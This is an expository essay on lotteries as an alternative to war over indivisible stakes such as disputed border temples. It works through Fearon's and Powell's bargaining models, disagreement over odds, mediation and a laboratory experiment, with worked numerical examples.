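# Settling conflicts over indivisible stakes by lottery instead of fighting

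## What a settlement lottery is and what it replaces

A settlement lottery is an agreement between claimants to award a disputed thing to one of them by random draw, at odds they set beforehand, instead of fighting over it. The idea is mainly of interest when the thing is indivisible, meaning that only one party can hold it or that it loses most of its value when split. A fight over such a thing also ends with one side holding it, partly by luck, and both sides suffer losses in the fighting. Most of the theory comes from political scientists who study why wars happen.

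One such dispute is over a ruined temple on the border between Thailand and Cambodia. Both governments claim the temple, which Thais call Ta Kwai and Cambodians call Ta Krabey. Thai forces took control of it during the 2025 border clashes, which killed dozens of people, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand ceremony at disputed border temple draws Cambodia rebuke* (2026). When Thailand's defence and culture ministers attended a Buddhist ceremony there in April 2026, Cambodia's culture ministry protested that the temple is in Cambodian territory. Thailand has also registered the temple as a historic site under Thai law, according to Kiripost's *Thailand Registers Khnar and Ta Krabey Temples as Heritage Sites*, and Cambodia demands its return. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Rejects Thai Allegations, Protests Activities at Border Heritage Sites* (2026) indicates that the ministry was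 still protesting in October 2026.

The fighting did a lot of harm, including to the things the two countries were fighting over. At Preah Vihear, a more famous temple on the same border, Cambodia's culture ministry counted damage in 142 places after the July clashes and in 420 more after the December clashes. Cambodia also said that more than 640,000 people were displaced from the border regions. Both sets of figures appear in the Associated Press article *A 1,000-year-old cliff-top temple lies battered after Cambodia-Thailand border clashes* (2026), which notes that no independent evaluation of the damage is available.

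Suppose that the two governments had tossed a coin for Ta Krabey instead. One of them would now hold the temple and the other would not, which is also how things stand after the fighting. (The clashes were about more than one temple, so the comparison is too neat, but it gives the shape of the proposal.)

### War as a costly lottery

To say what the coin toss would have saved, one needs some way of putting a value on a fight before anyone knows who will win it. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, used a very simple one. Two sides, A and B, contest a stake, and the whole of it is worth 1 to whoever gets it. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B wins with probability 1 − p, and the winner takes everything. Each side also pays a cost whether it wins or loses, cA for A and cB for B. On average, then, fighting is worth

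- p − cA to A, and
- 1 − p − cB to B.

This model is the costly lottery. It ignores nearly everything about how wars go, but it keeps one idea that almost all analysts of war accept, that a war is a gamble whose result may depend on accidents. The costs cA and cB are in the same units as the stake, so they measure how costly fighting is relative to what there is to win. Two countries with little to gain from beating each other therefore have a high cA and cB, even if neither expects much damage.

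In Fearon's example, two players can keep 100 dollars if they agree on how to divide it. Otherwise either can start a war, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance at the full 100. Fighting is therefore worth 30 dollars to each player (half of 100, less 20), so neither should accept less than that in a bargain. But any division that gives each more than 30 is better for both than war. In whole dollars, these divisions range from 31 and 69 to 69 and 31.

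The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Let x be A's share of the stake. A prefers a settlement to fighting if x is more than p − cA. B gets 1 − x and prefers the settlement if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which means x is less than p + cB. The range therefore runs from p − cA to p + cB, and its width is cA + cB, the two sides' combined cost of fighting. In the example, that cost is 40 for a prize of 100, and the range runs from 30 to 70. A change in the balance of strength shifts the range but doesn't narrow it. If A had a 70 per cent chance of winning and the costs were the same, the range would run from 50 to 90.

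Fearon needed three assumptions to get this result. One is that there is some true probability p that A would win, and that both sides know there is, even if their estimates of it differ. (If both are too optimistic, they may not see that a range of acceptable settlements exists.) Another is that both sides are either risk-neutral or risk-averse. A risk-neutral party values an even chance at 100 the same as a certain 50, while a risk-averse party would accept a certain amount somewhat below 50 instead. Risk aversion tends to widen the range. If each side would swap its even chance at 100 for a certain 40, they could settle on any division that gives each between 40 and 60, even if fighting cost them nothing. The assumption excludes leaders who enjoy the gamble, whom Fearon compared to compulsive gamblers. He thought few leaders have been like this, and named Hitler as a possible exception.

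The remaining assumption is that the two sides can cut the stake wherever they like.

### When the stake cannot be divided

Suppose the stake cannot be divided, but is still worth 100, and a fight is still worth 30 to each side. The only possible settlements give everything to A or everything to B, and whichever side gets nothing would rather fight for its 30. The bargaining range still runs from 30 to 70, but no possible settlement falls within it, because each side's share must be either 0 or 100.

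This doesn't happen with every indivisible stake. B will let A have the whole stake if fighting is worth zero or less to B, that is, if cB is at least 1 − p. Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of winning and the costs are still 20 each. Fighting is then worth 70 to A and minus 10 to B, so B does better to give up the stake, and there is no war for a lottery to replace. Very high costs have a similar effect, since a side with an even chance at 100 has no reason to fight if fighting would cost it 60. The problem arises when each side's chance of winning is high enough, relative to its costs, to make fighting worthwhile. Fearon wrote that small costs and bad luck could make for a rational war.

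A stake is indivisible in practice if neither claimant would want half of it, even if it could be physically split, as a fence could split a temple. In India, Hindus and Muslims long disputed a site at Ayodhya, where a 16th-century mosque stood until a Hindu mob demolished it in 1992. In 2010 a High Court divided the ground into thirds, two for Hindu parties and one for the Sunni Waqf Board, a Muslim body, and all the parties appealed, according to the Indian news site BOOM. The appeals alone are weak evidence that the site was indivisible, because a claimant that thinks it has a fair chance at the whole site, and for which another round in court costs little, may refuse a third even if a third would be perfectly useful to it. The Supreme Court's reasoning in 2019 is better evidence. The judges set the division aside partly because nobody had sued for partition, but they also observed, as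 Deccan Herald reported, that the site measures only 1,500 square yards and that dividing it would serve neither side's interest nor bring lasting peace.

Some scholars think the parties create indivisibility during a dispute, and Powell (2006) cites two of them in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Hassner holds that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that territory comes to look that way as a dispute over it drags on. Goddard holds that indivisibility depends on how the parties justify their claims while they bargain. If Hassner and Goddard are right, a stake can become indivisible, and perhaps stop being so, without any physical change to it. For the arithmetic above, it matters whether each side would reject every division the other could offer, not how it came to that position.

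### Ways of making intermediate bargains

Fearon accepted that indivisibility could in principle explain a war between rational states, but he doubted that it often does. He argued that most disputes between states involve several issues, and that states can usually offer something else to compensate the side that gives up the indivisible stake.

The obvious option instead of dividing the stake is a side payment, which is money or another good that one party gives the other to make a settlement acceptable. If A takes the whole stake of 100 and pays B 50, each ends up with 50, as if they had split the stake equally. Any payment between 30 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting, so side payments restore the whole bargaining range without dividing the stake. States have often traded territory for money. Fearon mentions that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from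 Russia, and that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898, which might have avoided a war. The payment can also be land. At Ayodhya, the Supreme Court gave the entire site to the Hindu side and ordered that five acres elsewhere in the town be allotted for a mosque (Rai 2019, *The Ayodhya Dispute in India*). A court imposed those terms, so they don't show that the two communities would have agreed to such a bargain themselves.

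Side payments fail when the buyer lacks the means or the seller won't sell at any price. Fearon noted that rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries traded land much more easily than their successors could, which he attributed partly to the domestic consequences of nationalism. A government that can't be seen to sell a temple has the same problem.

Fearon also suggested, briefly, that when an issue can end in only two ways, "some sort of random allocation or alternation" between the two could in principle create intermediate bargains. His example of random allocation was the Mafia, whose bosses had apparently avoided costly internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. For alternation, he used the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian war. He remarked that doubtless nobody had thought of letting the two candidates reign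 in alternate years, and that the idea would have broken too many conventions to work domestically. He concluded that in such cases one should ask what stops leaders from creating the intermediate settlement, and he expected the answer to lie more often in domestic politics than in the nature of the stake.

Alternation divides the stake by time, so it suits only things that last and can be handed over, and the party in possession has to leave at every handover. A lottery divides the chance of getting the stake. Each side can hold a 50 per cent chance of a whole temple, or a 40 per cent chance, and chances can be divided as finely as money. When the stake is worth 100, a fair coin toss is worth 50 to each side on average, compared with 30 from fighting. Powell later argued that indivisibility can't cause wars, because the parties could always hold a draw with the same odds as the fight but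 without its costs, and that the real obstacle is the difficulty of commitment. Each side still risks getting nothing in a draw, so a risk-averse party would prefer a division or a payment if it could get one.

### Before and after the draw

That average of 50 holds only until the draw. Economists use ex ante for how things stand before an uncertain event and ex post for how they stand once the result is known. In Fearon's account, even a war that both sides thought worth the risk ex ante is wasteful ex post, because they could have reached the same result without the losses of fighting. A lottery avoids that waste, but it leaves two parties who were equally content ex ante far apart ex post, one with a stake worth 100 and the other with nothing.

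The loser can still fight, and in the example a fight is still worth 30 to it. It may therefore prefer to break its promise to respect the draw, even though both sides had good reason to make that promise. A commitment is an arrangement that makes a party carry out such a promise anyway. People inside a functioning state can easily commit themselves by signing a contract, since a court will enforce it. Governments can also take each other to court, but no police enforce the judgments. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, ruled in 1962 that Preah Vihear and a small area around it belong to Cambodia, not Thailand, and it reaffirmed the ruling in 2013. Armed conflict still broke out at the temple in 2008, 2011 and 2025. A judgment is not a coin toss, and the two countries also disagree about the border in general, but the loser of a draw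 would have been at least as free to fight on as Thailand was after the ruling.

A lottery for the temple, or for the 100, therefore works only if several conditions hold. Each side must expect to do better from the lottery than from fighting. They must agree on the odds, although each has a reason to exaggerate its chances of winning a war. Someone must make the draw so that neither side can rig it, and each side must be able to check that the other hasn't. Once the result is out, the loser must let the winner keep the prize.

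## Why both sides can gain from a lottery instead of a fight

Powell proved that a lottery is better for both sides than a fight with the same odds, because it avoids the losses of fighting. His proof built on Fearon's short remarks about random allocation and on an unpublished manuscript by the war theorist R. Harrison Wagner.

### Powell's proof

Powell counted the cost of fighting a little differently from Fearon. He supposed that fighting destroys a fraction d of the stake's value, so the winner takes what is left and the loser gets nothing. If A wins with probability p, a fight is worth

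- p(1 − d) to A, and
- (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

Suppose the two sides agree to hold a lottery instead of fighting, with the stake going to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p. This agreement is worth p to A and 1 − p to B. As long as fighting destroys anything and each side has some chance of winning, both do better with the lottery.

The example of the stake worth 100 fits this version if d is 0.4. The winner of a fight then gets 60, so an even chance of winning is worth 30, while a fair coin toss is worth 50. The lottery is better than a fight in both versions, but they differ for weak parties. If fighting takes a fixed amount from each side, a side with a poor chance of winning may prefer to give up the stake. In Powell's version, a fight is always worth a little more than nothing, so even a very weak side would rather fight than concede.

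Powell also let G stand for any way of settling the dispute that destroys some of the value at stake, however complicated, provided that both sides know everything relevant about it. G might include threats, rejected offers, a siege and a surrender. The proof uses only four numbers: the probabilities pA and pB that the dispute ends in A's or B's favour, and the average fractions of the value, dA and dB, that are lost when A or B prevails. G is then worth pA(1 − dA) to A and pB(1 − dB) to B. Suppose A has a 30 per cent chance of a quick victory that destroys a fifth of the value, and a 20 per cent chance of a slow one that destroys 70 per cent. A's overall chance is 50 per cent, and the average loss when it wins is 40 per cent, so G is worth 30 to A, as before. A draw with probabilities pA and pB that destroys none of the value is better for both sides, whatever happens inside G.

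Powell compared this to a dispute over a contract. Going to court is expensive, so both parties will prefer binding arbitration if it gives them roughly the same chance of winning. But if the loser can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway, the parties gain little from arbitration.

This is why Powell concluded that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. To explain a war between rational parties, one has to explain why they passed up a settlement that both preferred. Indivisibility doesn't remove every such settlement, because both sides still prefer a lottery to fighting. If they agree about their chances of winning and fight anyway, it must be because they can't rely on each other to respect the lottery's result. Fearon had counted indivisibility as a third possible explanation for war, alongside private information and commitment problems, but Powell kept only the other two.

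*The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli 2009) repeats Powell's argument in a note but still lists indivisibility separately among five reasons why bargaining fails. There is a case for listing it separately. Suppose the stake of 100 could be split equally. Each side would then hold 50, more than the 30 it expects from a fight, so the agreement would be self-enforcing, meaning that each side would prefer to keep it without being forced to. (As Jackson and Morelli point out, this can fail if the split changes the balance of strength, or if attacking first brings a large advantage.) A lottery, however, leaves one side with nothing. So Powell is right that binding promises would solve the problem, but in this example they are necessary because the stake is indivisible.

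### Parties that like risk

A party that enjoys gambling might seem to be an exception. Fearon assumed that neither side does, because a gambler may prefer a fight to any guaranteed share of the stake. Suppose that each side values a share of x out of 100 at x²/100, so the whole is worth 100 but half is worth 25. A fight with even chances and a cost of 20 to each side is worth 30 to each, so both prefer it to an equal split. No other split would satisfy both sides either, because each would need a share of about 55 to prefer it to a fight.

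A coin toss is still worth 50 to each side. It offers the same gamble as fighting without the damage, so both sides gain whether they like risk, dislike it or are indifferent to it. Powell credited Fearon with pointing out to him in correspondence that the argument extends to parties that like risk.

Fearon noted that a party's attitude to risk is defined relative to whatever is being measured, such as money or territory, so the parties in this example don't need to like gambling in general. A government that values half a temple at a quarter of the whole will choose between splits and gambles exactly as a gambler would, even if it is very cautious about everything else. An indivisible stake is the extreme case, in which any share short of the whole is worth nothing, so the same lottery works for both risk-seeking parties and indivisible stakes.

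### How the odds divide the saving

If the draw has the same odds as the fight, each side saves exactly its own cost of fighting. Other odds can also leave both better off. Suppose the stake is worth 1 and the costs of fighting are fixed at cA and cB, as in Fearon's model. Let p be A's chance of winning the fight and q its chance of winning the draw. Compared with fighting, A gains q − (p − cA) and B gains (p + cB) − q. Both gain if q lies between p − cA and p + cB, which is also the bargaining range for shares of a divisible stake. Each side's reservation odds, the lowest chance of winning at which it would accept the draw instead of fighting, set the ends of this range. These odds are p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B.

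The two gains always add up to cA + cB, the combined cost of fighting. Choosing q therefore only decides how the sides share that saving. For equal gains, set the two expressions equal and solve for q:

q = p + (cB − cA)/2

Suppose the stake is worth 1 to each side, each is equally likely to win a fight, and fighting would lower A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.3. A fight is then worth 0.4 to A and 0.2 to B, so both do better with a lottery in which A's chance of winning, q, is between 0.4 and 0.8.

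| A's chance in the draw | A's gain over fighting | B's gain over fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The gains are equal at q = 0.6, which gives each side 0.2. (The formula can produce a q above 1 or below 0, but only when one side's costs are so high that it would give up the stake without a draw.)

Equal gains may not seem fair. The two sides are equally likely to win a fight, yet B gets only a 40 per cent chance in the draw because fighting would hurt it more. B might well insist on a fair coin, and A would still gain 0.1 from agreeing. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either answer. Which odds the parties would settle on depends on how they bargain. In the simplest bargaining game that Powell analysed, one side makes a single offer, which the other can accept or reject. The side making the offer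 concedes just enough to prevent a fight and keeps the whole saving. In the example, if B made the offer, it would give A a 40 per cent chance, and if A made it, A would demand an 80 per cent chance.

### When a payment or a split is better

If the two sides can pay each other, they can usually do better than a lottery. A payment lets risk-averse parties avoid the gamble, and helps when the parties value the stake differently. Suppose the stake is worth 100 to A and 60 to B. A fair lottery is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and half the time the stake goes to B, who values it less. If A instead buys out B's claim for 45, A ends up with 55 and B with 45, so both prefer the sale.

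Jackson and Morelli agree with Fearon that states can usually find some way to compensate each other. But compensation has its own commitment problem, since the recipient can accept it and then demand more or attack. Jackson and Morelli's example is the Munich Agreement of 1938, after which Hitler invaded Czechoslovakia anyway.

A lottery is more useful when a payment is impossible or too small. Suppose neither side can raise more than 20. If A kept the stake and paid B 20, B would rather fight, because fighting is worth 30 to it. But they could toss a coin for the stake and have the winner pay the loser 20. The winner would end up with 80 and the loser with 20, so each side would get 50 on average, with less risk than in a toss without the payment.

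A lottery can also be better than splitting the stake when half is worth less than half as much as the whole. A harbour, for example, may become too small for large ships once a border runs through it. Suppose that, for each side, a fight is worth 30 and a coin toss for the whole stake is worth 50. If half the stake is worth 35, both sides prefer an equal split to a fight, but they should prefer the coin toss to either. If half is worth less than 30, they would rather fight than split. If it is worth more than 50, they should split.

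These comparisons assume that the loser of the toss will respect the result. After the wasteful split, each side holds 35 and has no reason to start a fight worth 30, but the loser of the toss holds nothing and could gain by fighting. Two governments that don't trust each other might therefore be wise to accept the split, even though each loses 15.

### What the proof assumes

Powell's proof requires both sides to agree on the chances. Rivals who each overrate their own strength may find that no odds satisfy both.

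The argument also requires the draw to reproduce everything a party could get from fighting, and a fight often does more than decide who ends up with the stake. For example, it can let a party hold the stake in the meantime. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) gives the example of the Tamil Tigers, who began a war for a separate state in Sri Lanka in 1983. The government eventually defeated them, but for more than two decades they held territory, with a capital, courts and a bank. If the Tigers had agreed to a draw at the start, at odds that reflected their poor chance of winning the war, they would probably have lost it and had none of this.

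In the model that Spaniel and colleagues built, a war lasts for a number of periods, each side holds a fixed share of the good until it ends, and one side may care more about the near future than the other. Suppose that B holds all of a territory during a war, but A has an 80 per cent chance of winning it in the end. B puts 90 per cent of the weight on the war years and 10 per cent on what follows, while A puts 20 per cent on the war years and 80 per cent on what follows. Fighting costs each side 0.1 per period, where holding the whole territory for a period is worth 1. Then, averaged over time with those weights, fighting is worth

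- 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 to B, and
- 0.2 × (0 − 0.1) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.62 to A.

B won't accept less than an 83 per cent chance in an immediate draw, and A won't accept less than 62 per cent. These minimums add up to 145 per cent, so no immediate draw can satisfy both.

A delayed draw could leave both sides better off than fighting. If B kept the territory for as long as the war would have lasted, and the two sides then held a draw at A's 80 per cent odds, the arrangement would be worth 0.92 to B and 0.64 to A. Powell's argument therefore still holds, but the agreement now depends on B giving up territory it has held for years if it loses the draw. Spaniel and colleagues doubt that a party in B's position would keep such a promise, and they compare the problem to enforcing a weighted coin flip over an indivisible good. In their model this kind of war can't happen if the two sides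 are equally patient, or if the war would end immediately or go on for ever.

Fighting may also end the costs of peace. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that rivals at peace must keep paying for the forces that protect their agreement, and may prefer a war that removes the threat for good. Suppose these forces would cost each side 25 after a coin toss, but a war would eliminate one rival and make the forces unnecessary. The toss is then worth 25, while the war is still worth 30. A lottery could match the war only if the loser also disarmed, a much bigger concession than handing over a temple. Unlike a lottery, a fight can also leave the loser too weak to try again.

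Finally, the proof assumes that nobody values fighting, or winning by force, for its own sake. Fearon made an exception for states that enjoy war as "a consumption good", and Slantchev remarks that if groups fought for war's sake, their failure to make peace would not be a puzzle. But a taste for victory has to be quite strong to rule out a lottery. In the example with costs of 20 each, suppose the winner of a fight gains glory as well as the stake. The glory would have to be worth 40 for a fight (half of 140, less 20) to be as good as a coin toss. Jackson and Morelli consider wars driven purely by revenge rare, and give the Greeks' war against Troy in the *Iliad* as an example.

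They take more seriously the problem of leaders who decide on a war but don't bear its full cost. If the two leaders feel only a quarter of their countries' costs, a fight is worth 45 to each of them. Both leaders should still prefer a coin toss, but the range of odds both would accept shrinks from 30–70 to 45–55. If each leader also expects a personal benefit worth 10 from the war, such as staying in power, a fight is worth 55 and neither will agree to a fair toss, however much their countries would gain from it.

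## Setting the odds when rivals disagree about who would win

Powell's proof requires the two sides to agree on their chances in a fight. Suppose they don't. A puts its own chance of victory at pA, B puts its own at pB, and the two numbers may add up to more than 1. With costs cA and cB, measured as fractions of the stake, A expects pA − cA from a fight and rejects any draw that gives it less. B expects pB − cB, so it rejects any draw in which A's chance q is above 1 − pB + cB. Some q suits both sides only if pA − cA is no higher than 1 − pB + cB, which rearranges to

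pA + pB − 1 ≤ cA + cB

Both rivals can accept a lottery as long as their excess optimism doesn't exceed their combined cost of fighting. Their excess optimism is the amount by which their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%.

Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, B puts its own at 0.7, and fighting would do each side damage equal to 0.2 of the stake's value. Their excess optimism is 0.5, which exceeds the combined damage of 0.4. A insists on at least a 0.6 chance in the draw and B on at least 0.5, so no odds satisfy both. If the damage to each side were 0.3, A would settle for 0.5 and B for 0.4, and any chance for A between 0.5 and 0.6 would satisfy both. Rivals can therefore disagree quite a lot and still agree to a draw. With damage of 0.2 each, for example, both could believe they had a 69 per cent chance of winning and still prefer a fair coin toss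 to fighting.

The same condition applies to splitting a divisible stake. In Fearon's 100-dollar example, a player who is sure of winning won't take less than 80 dollars. If both players are sure of winning, they can't agree on any division.

Fearon thought something like this happened before the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Those estimates add up to nearly 1.5, so for any odds to suit both sides, the costs of war would have needed to total about half the value of the stake.

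### Honest disagreement and private information

Two general staffs can study the same armies and reach different conclusions, because wars are complicated and people reason about them in different ways. Patriotism can also inflate their estimates of their own chances. Fearon accepted that both happen, but he didn't count either as a fully rational cause of war. By his strict definition of rationality, parties with the same information reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement between rational parties must come from something one side knows and the other doesn't.

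Two rivals can each think they will probably win, even if both reason correctly from what they know. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own type. A strong side beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and sides of the same type each have a 50 per cent chance. A strong side then puts its chance of winning at 65 per cent, the average of 80 and 50. If both are strong, their estimates add up to 130 per cent.

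Rivals could settle their disagreement about who would win by telling each other the truth, but a weak side would gain by claiming to be strong. If the lottery's odds depend on estimated strength, a side that persuades its rival that its chance of winning a fight is 0.6 instead of 0.5 can hope to raise its chance in the lottery by ten percentage points. Fearon showed that statements alone can't help in a simple bargaining game where one side makes a demand and the other gives in or fights. If the side making the demand believed such statements, its rival would always make whichever statement brought the mildest demand. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave this little weight, and their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

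A side may also hide its strength. In 1904, Japan had a good plan of attack and much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's. Revealing these might have convinced the Russians that their chances were worse than they thought, but it would also have helped them prepare. Models of arbitration usually leave out this danger because, as Balzer and Schneider (2019) point out in *Belief Management and Optimal Arbitration*, they commonly assume that what the parties learn during arbitration does not affect what they do if it fails. Balzer and Schneider's framework allows for this effect.

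### When peace can be guaranteed

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies what rules can achieve when participants have private information and will lie if it benefits them. In *Conflict and the Social Contract*, Bester and Wärneryd (2006) used it to ask whether any agreement could prevent a fight between two sides that each know only their own strength. In their model, as in Powell's, a fight destroys a fixed fraction of the stake. The parties divide the stake into shares, but because they are risk-neutral, the results apply equally to chances of winning the whole stake in a lottery.

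If an agreement rules out fighting altogether, a party risks nothing by lying, so it will make whatever claim gets it the best terms. The terms therefore can't reward a claim of strength. So if any agreement can guarantee peace, one whose odds stay the same whatever the parties say about themselves can too. Each side must find those odds acceptable even if it is as strong as it could possibly be.

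In the example, a strong side wins 65 per cent of its fights. If a fight destroys 20 of the 100 at stake, fighting is worth 52 to a strong side (65 per cent of 80). If A and B are both strong, each would want at least a 52 per cent chance, so no agreement can guarantee peace. A fair coin would satisfy every type only if a fight destroyed at least about 23 per cent of the stake. If a fight destroys more than half the stake, a fair coin always works, because even a side certain to win would get less than 50 by fighting.

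Peace is harder to guarantee when rivals are more likely to be weak. If nine in ten rivals are weak, a strong side expects to win 77 per cent of the time, and it will accept a fair coin toss only if fighting would destroy at least about 35 per cent of the stake's value. If only one in ten is weak, a loss of 6 per cent is enough.

When peace can't be guaranteed, the best an arbitrator can do is to keep fights rare. With damage of 20 and equal numbers of strong and weak, Bester and Wärneryd's formulas give the following scheme:

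- Two sides that report being weak toss a fair coin.
- A side that reports being strong gets a 60 per cent chance against one that reports being weak.
- Two sides that both report being strong fight 57 per cent of the time, and otherwise toss a fair coin.

The risk of a fight deters lying. A weak side that claims to be strong gets better odds against another weak side, but it risks having to fight a strong one, and it would win that fight only one time in five. Overall, 14 per cent of disputes end in a fight. If the arbitrator could offer only a fair coin, every strong side would refuse it, and three-quarters of disputes would end in a fight.

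Bester and Wärneryd assume that someone can enforce the agreement, which makes peace easier to reach. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay found that when agreements are voluntary, every equilibrium carries some chance of war under fairly weak conditions. They also found that uncertainty about a rival's strength is a much greater obstacle to peace than uncertainty about its costs of war.

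Costs matter less, because if both sides know that a fight would be even, a fair coin beats fighting for both of them, whatever their costs. They may still fail to agree on it if one of them gambles on getting more. Suppose a fight is even and would cost A 0.2, and A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it would cost B 0.3 and a 20 per cent chance that it would cost B only 0.1. B would always accept a lottery that gives A a 0.6 chance of winning. If A demands a 0.8 chance instead, B accepts when its cost is high and fights when its cost is low. The bigger demand is worth 0.7 to A on average, more than the 0.6 from the safe offer, so A makes it and accepts a one-in-five risk of war. Fearon proved a general version of this result.

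### What a mediator adds

The arbitrator's scheme fails if a party can reject the odds after hearing them. A strong side that is offered a 60 per cent chance can infer that its rival is weak. Fighting a weak rival is worth 64 to the strong side (80 per cent of 80), so it would rather fight than accept the lottery.

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, found that a mediator with no power to enforce anything can get round this by meeting each side privately and then making a proposal that doesn't always reveal what the other side said. In their example, when a strong side faces a weak one, the mediator proposes a 64 per cent chance for the strong side about 69 per cent of the time, and a fair coin toss the rest of the time. This averages out at the same 60 per cent. A strong side offered 64 per cent has no reason to fight. A strong side offered a coin toss can't tell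 whether its rival is weak or strong, and given the probabilities, a fight is worth exactly 50 to it, so it gains nothing by refusing. The result is as peaceful as under binding arbitration.

Direct talks can work less well than mediation, because a weak side is more reluctant to admit weakness to its opponent than to a discreet third party. Hörner and colleagues found that mediation left a lower chance of war than one or two rounds of direct communication when fighting was very destructive or the uncertainty was large. They cite a count in which mediators took part in 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 per cent of those after 1990.

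The mediator must sometimes stop mediating and let two strong sides fight, because a mediator known to always keep trying for peace can't deter lying. Hörner and colleagues accept that mediation may then be no better than direct talks. Their model also gives each side a share that it prefers to a fight, but the loser of a lottery gets no such share. Confidentiality can bring both sides to the draw, but it gives the loser no reason to accept the result.

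### Odds that reward arming

So far each side's strength has been fixed. But if a stronger side gets better odds, each side has a reason to become stronger before the odds are set. The example gives a rough measure of what a party gains by being strong when half of its possible rivals are strong and a fight destroys 20 of the 100.

| Arrangement | Worth to a weak side | Worth to a strong side | Gain from being strong |
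|---|---|---|---|
| Always fighting | 28 | 52 | 24 |
| A draw at the odds of the fight | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| The arbitrator's scheme | 45 | 52 | 7 |

A lottery set at the odds of the fight rewards strength more than fighting does, because the winner gets the stake undamaged. If becoming strong cost 27, it would be worth doing for the lottery but not for a fight. (The two would reward strength equally if fighting took a fixed amount from each side, as in Fearon's model.) A lottery that is better for both sides in any given dispute could therefore leave them worse off once they have paid for the extra weapons.

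The arbitrator's scheme does much better here, since it gives most of the saving to the weak. A fair coin for everyone would remove the reward for arming, but strong sides would refuse it. Arming also has one benefit in Bester and Wärneryd's model, because peace is easier to guarantee when both sides are probably strong. They quote the Roman writer Vegetius, who advised those who want peace to prepare for war. But both sides must still pay to arm.

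### A fair coin offered to unequal rivals

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, tested in a laboratory whether two rivals will toss a coin instead of fighting when one is stronger. The players knew each other's strength, so the experiment did not test what happens when rivals disagree about their chances.

In their model, two players want an indivisible prize and can agree to settle it by a fair coin, whose result is binding. If either refuses, they compete by spending money, which neither gets back. Player 1 has strength a1 and spends e1, player 2 has strength a2 and spends e2, and player 1 wins with probability

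a1e1 / (a1e1 + a2e2)

In equilibrium both players spend the same amount, so player 1's chance of winning is a1/(a1 + a2). Player 1's expected payoff, after subtracting the spending, is the prize times the square of that chance. The weaker player always prefers the coin, but the stronger one prefers it only if its chance of winning is at most about 71 per cent, the point at which the square reaches a half.

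The economists recruited 180 students to compete in pairs for a prize of 100 over 30 rounds, swapping the strong and weak roles halfway through. Four randomly chosen rounds counted for money. In some sessions one player was four times as strong as the other, so the contest should have been worth 64 to the strong player and 4 to the weak one. In others one player was one and a half times as strong, so it should have been worth 36 to the strong player and 16 to the weak one. Half the sessions let players settle the contest by a coin flip, which was worth 50 to each, and the other half had no coin flip, for comparison. Strong players should always have refused the flip in the very unequal pairs and accepted it in the more equal ones.

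| | Very unequal pairs | Nearly equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate of conflict with the coin | 100% | 0% |
| Actual rate of conflict with the coin | 63% | 40% |
| Strong players who chose conflict | 60% | 33% |
| Weak players who chose conflict | 6% | 13% |
| Value left after spending, without the coin | 54.8 | 44.9 |
| Value left after spending, with the coin | 76.1 | 75.8 |

The coin toss prevented a lot of waste in both groups, and very unequal pairs fought more often, as predicted. But the model did not accurately predict how often people would fight. Strong players in the very unequal pairs accepted the coin toss in 40 per cent of rounds, although they could expect more from the contest. In the nearly equal pairs, strong players refused it a third of the time, although they could expect less from the contest than from the toss.

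Kimbrough and colleagues doubted that a preference for fairness, a dislike of risk or spite could explain this, since the first two should have reduced conflict in both groups and spite should have increased it in both. They suggested simple mistakes, which can only push a rate down from 100 per cent or up from zero, and weak incentives, since choosing wrongly cost the strong player only 14 in either case. Mistakes probably explain some of it, because strong players in the very unequal pairs refused the coin more often as the rounds went by, as one would expect if they were learning. It is therefore risky to count on strong parties staying so accommodating for long.

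Players were also offered only a fair coin. In the very unequal pairs, any odds that gave the strong player a 64 to 96 per cent chance of winning should have suited both players. Kimbrough and colleagues point out that a weighted coin could always be made acceptable to both sides, but they left testing this to others.

### Ways round the disagreement

When rivals honestly disagree about who would win, they can try to bring their estimates closer together, for instance by running a joint war game or simulation. Their estimates don't have to match for both to accept a draw. If the exercise lowered the estimates of the rivals who put their chances at 0.8 and 0.7, with costs of 0.2 each, to 0.74 and 0.64, both would accept a draw that gave A a 0.55 chance. Bester and Wärneryd found that better information about a rival's strength makes peace easier to guarantee, at least where extra strength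 brings diminishing returns.

Secrets make the odds much harder to set, because each side has to supply the data on its own forces and gains by making them look stronger. A trusted third party could run the simulation on confidential data and publish only the odds, but a side given an 80 per cent chance would then know that its rival was weak. The third party would have to make the odds less informative, as the mediator does.

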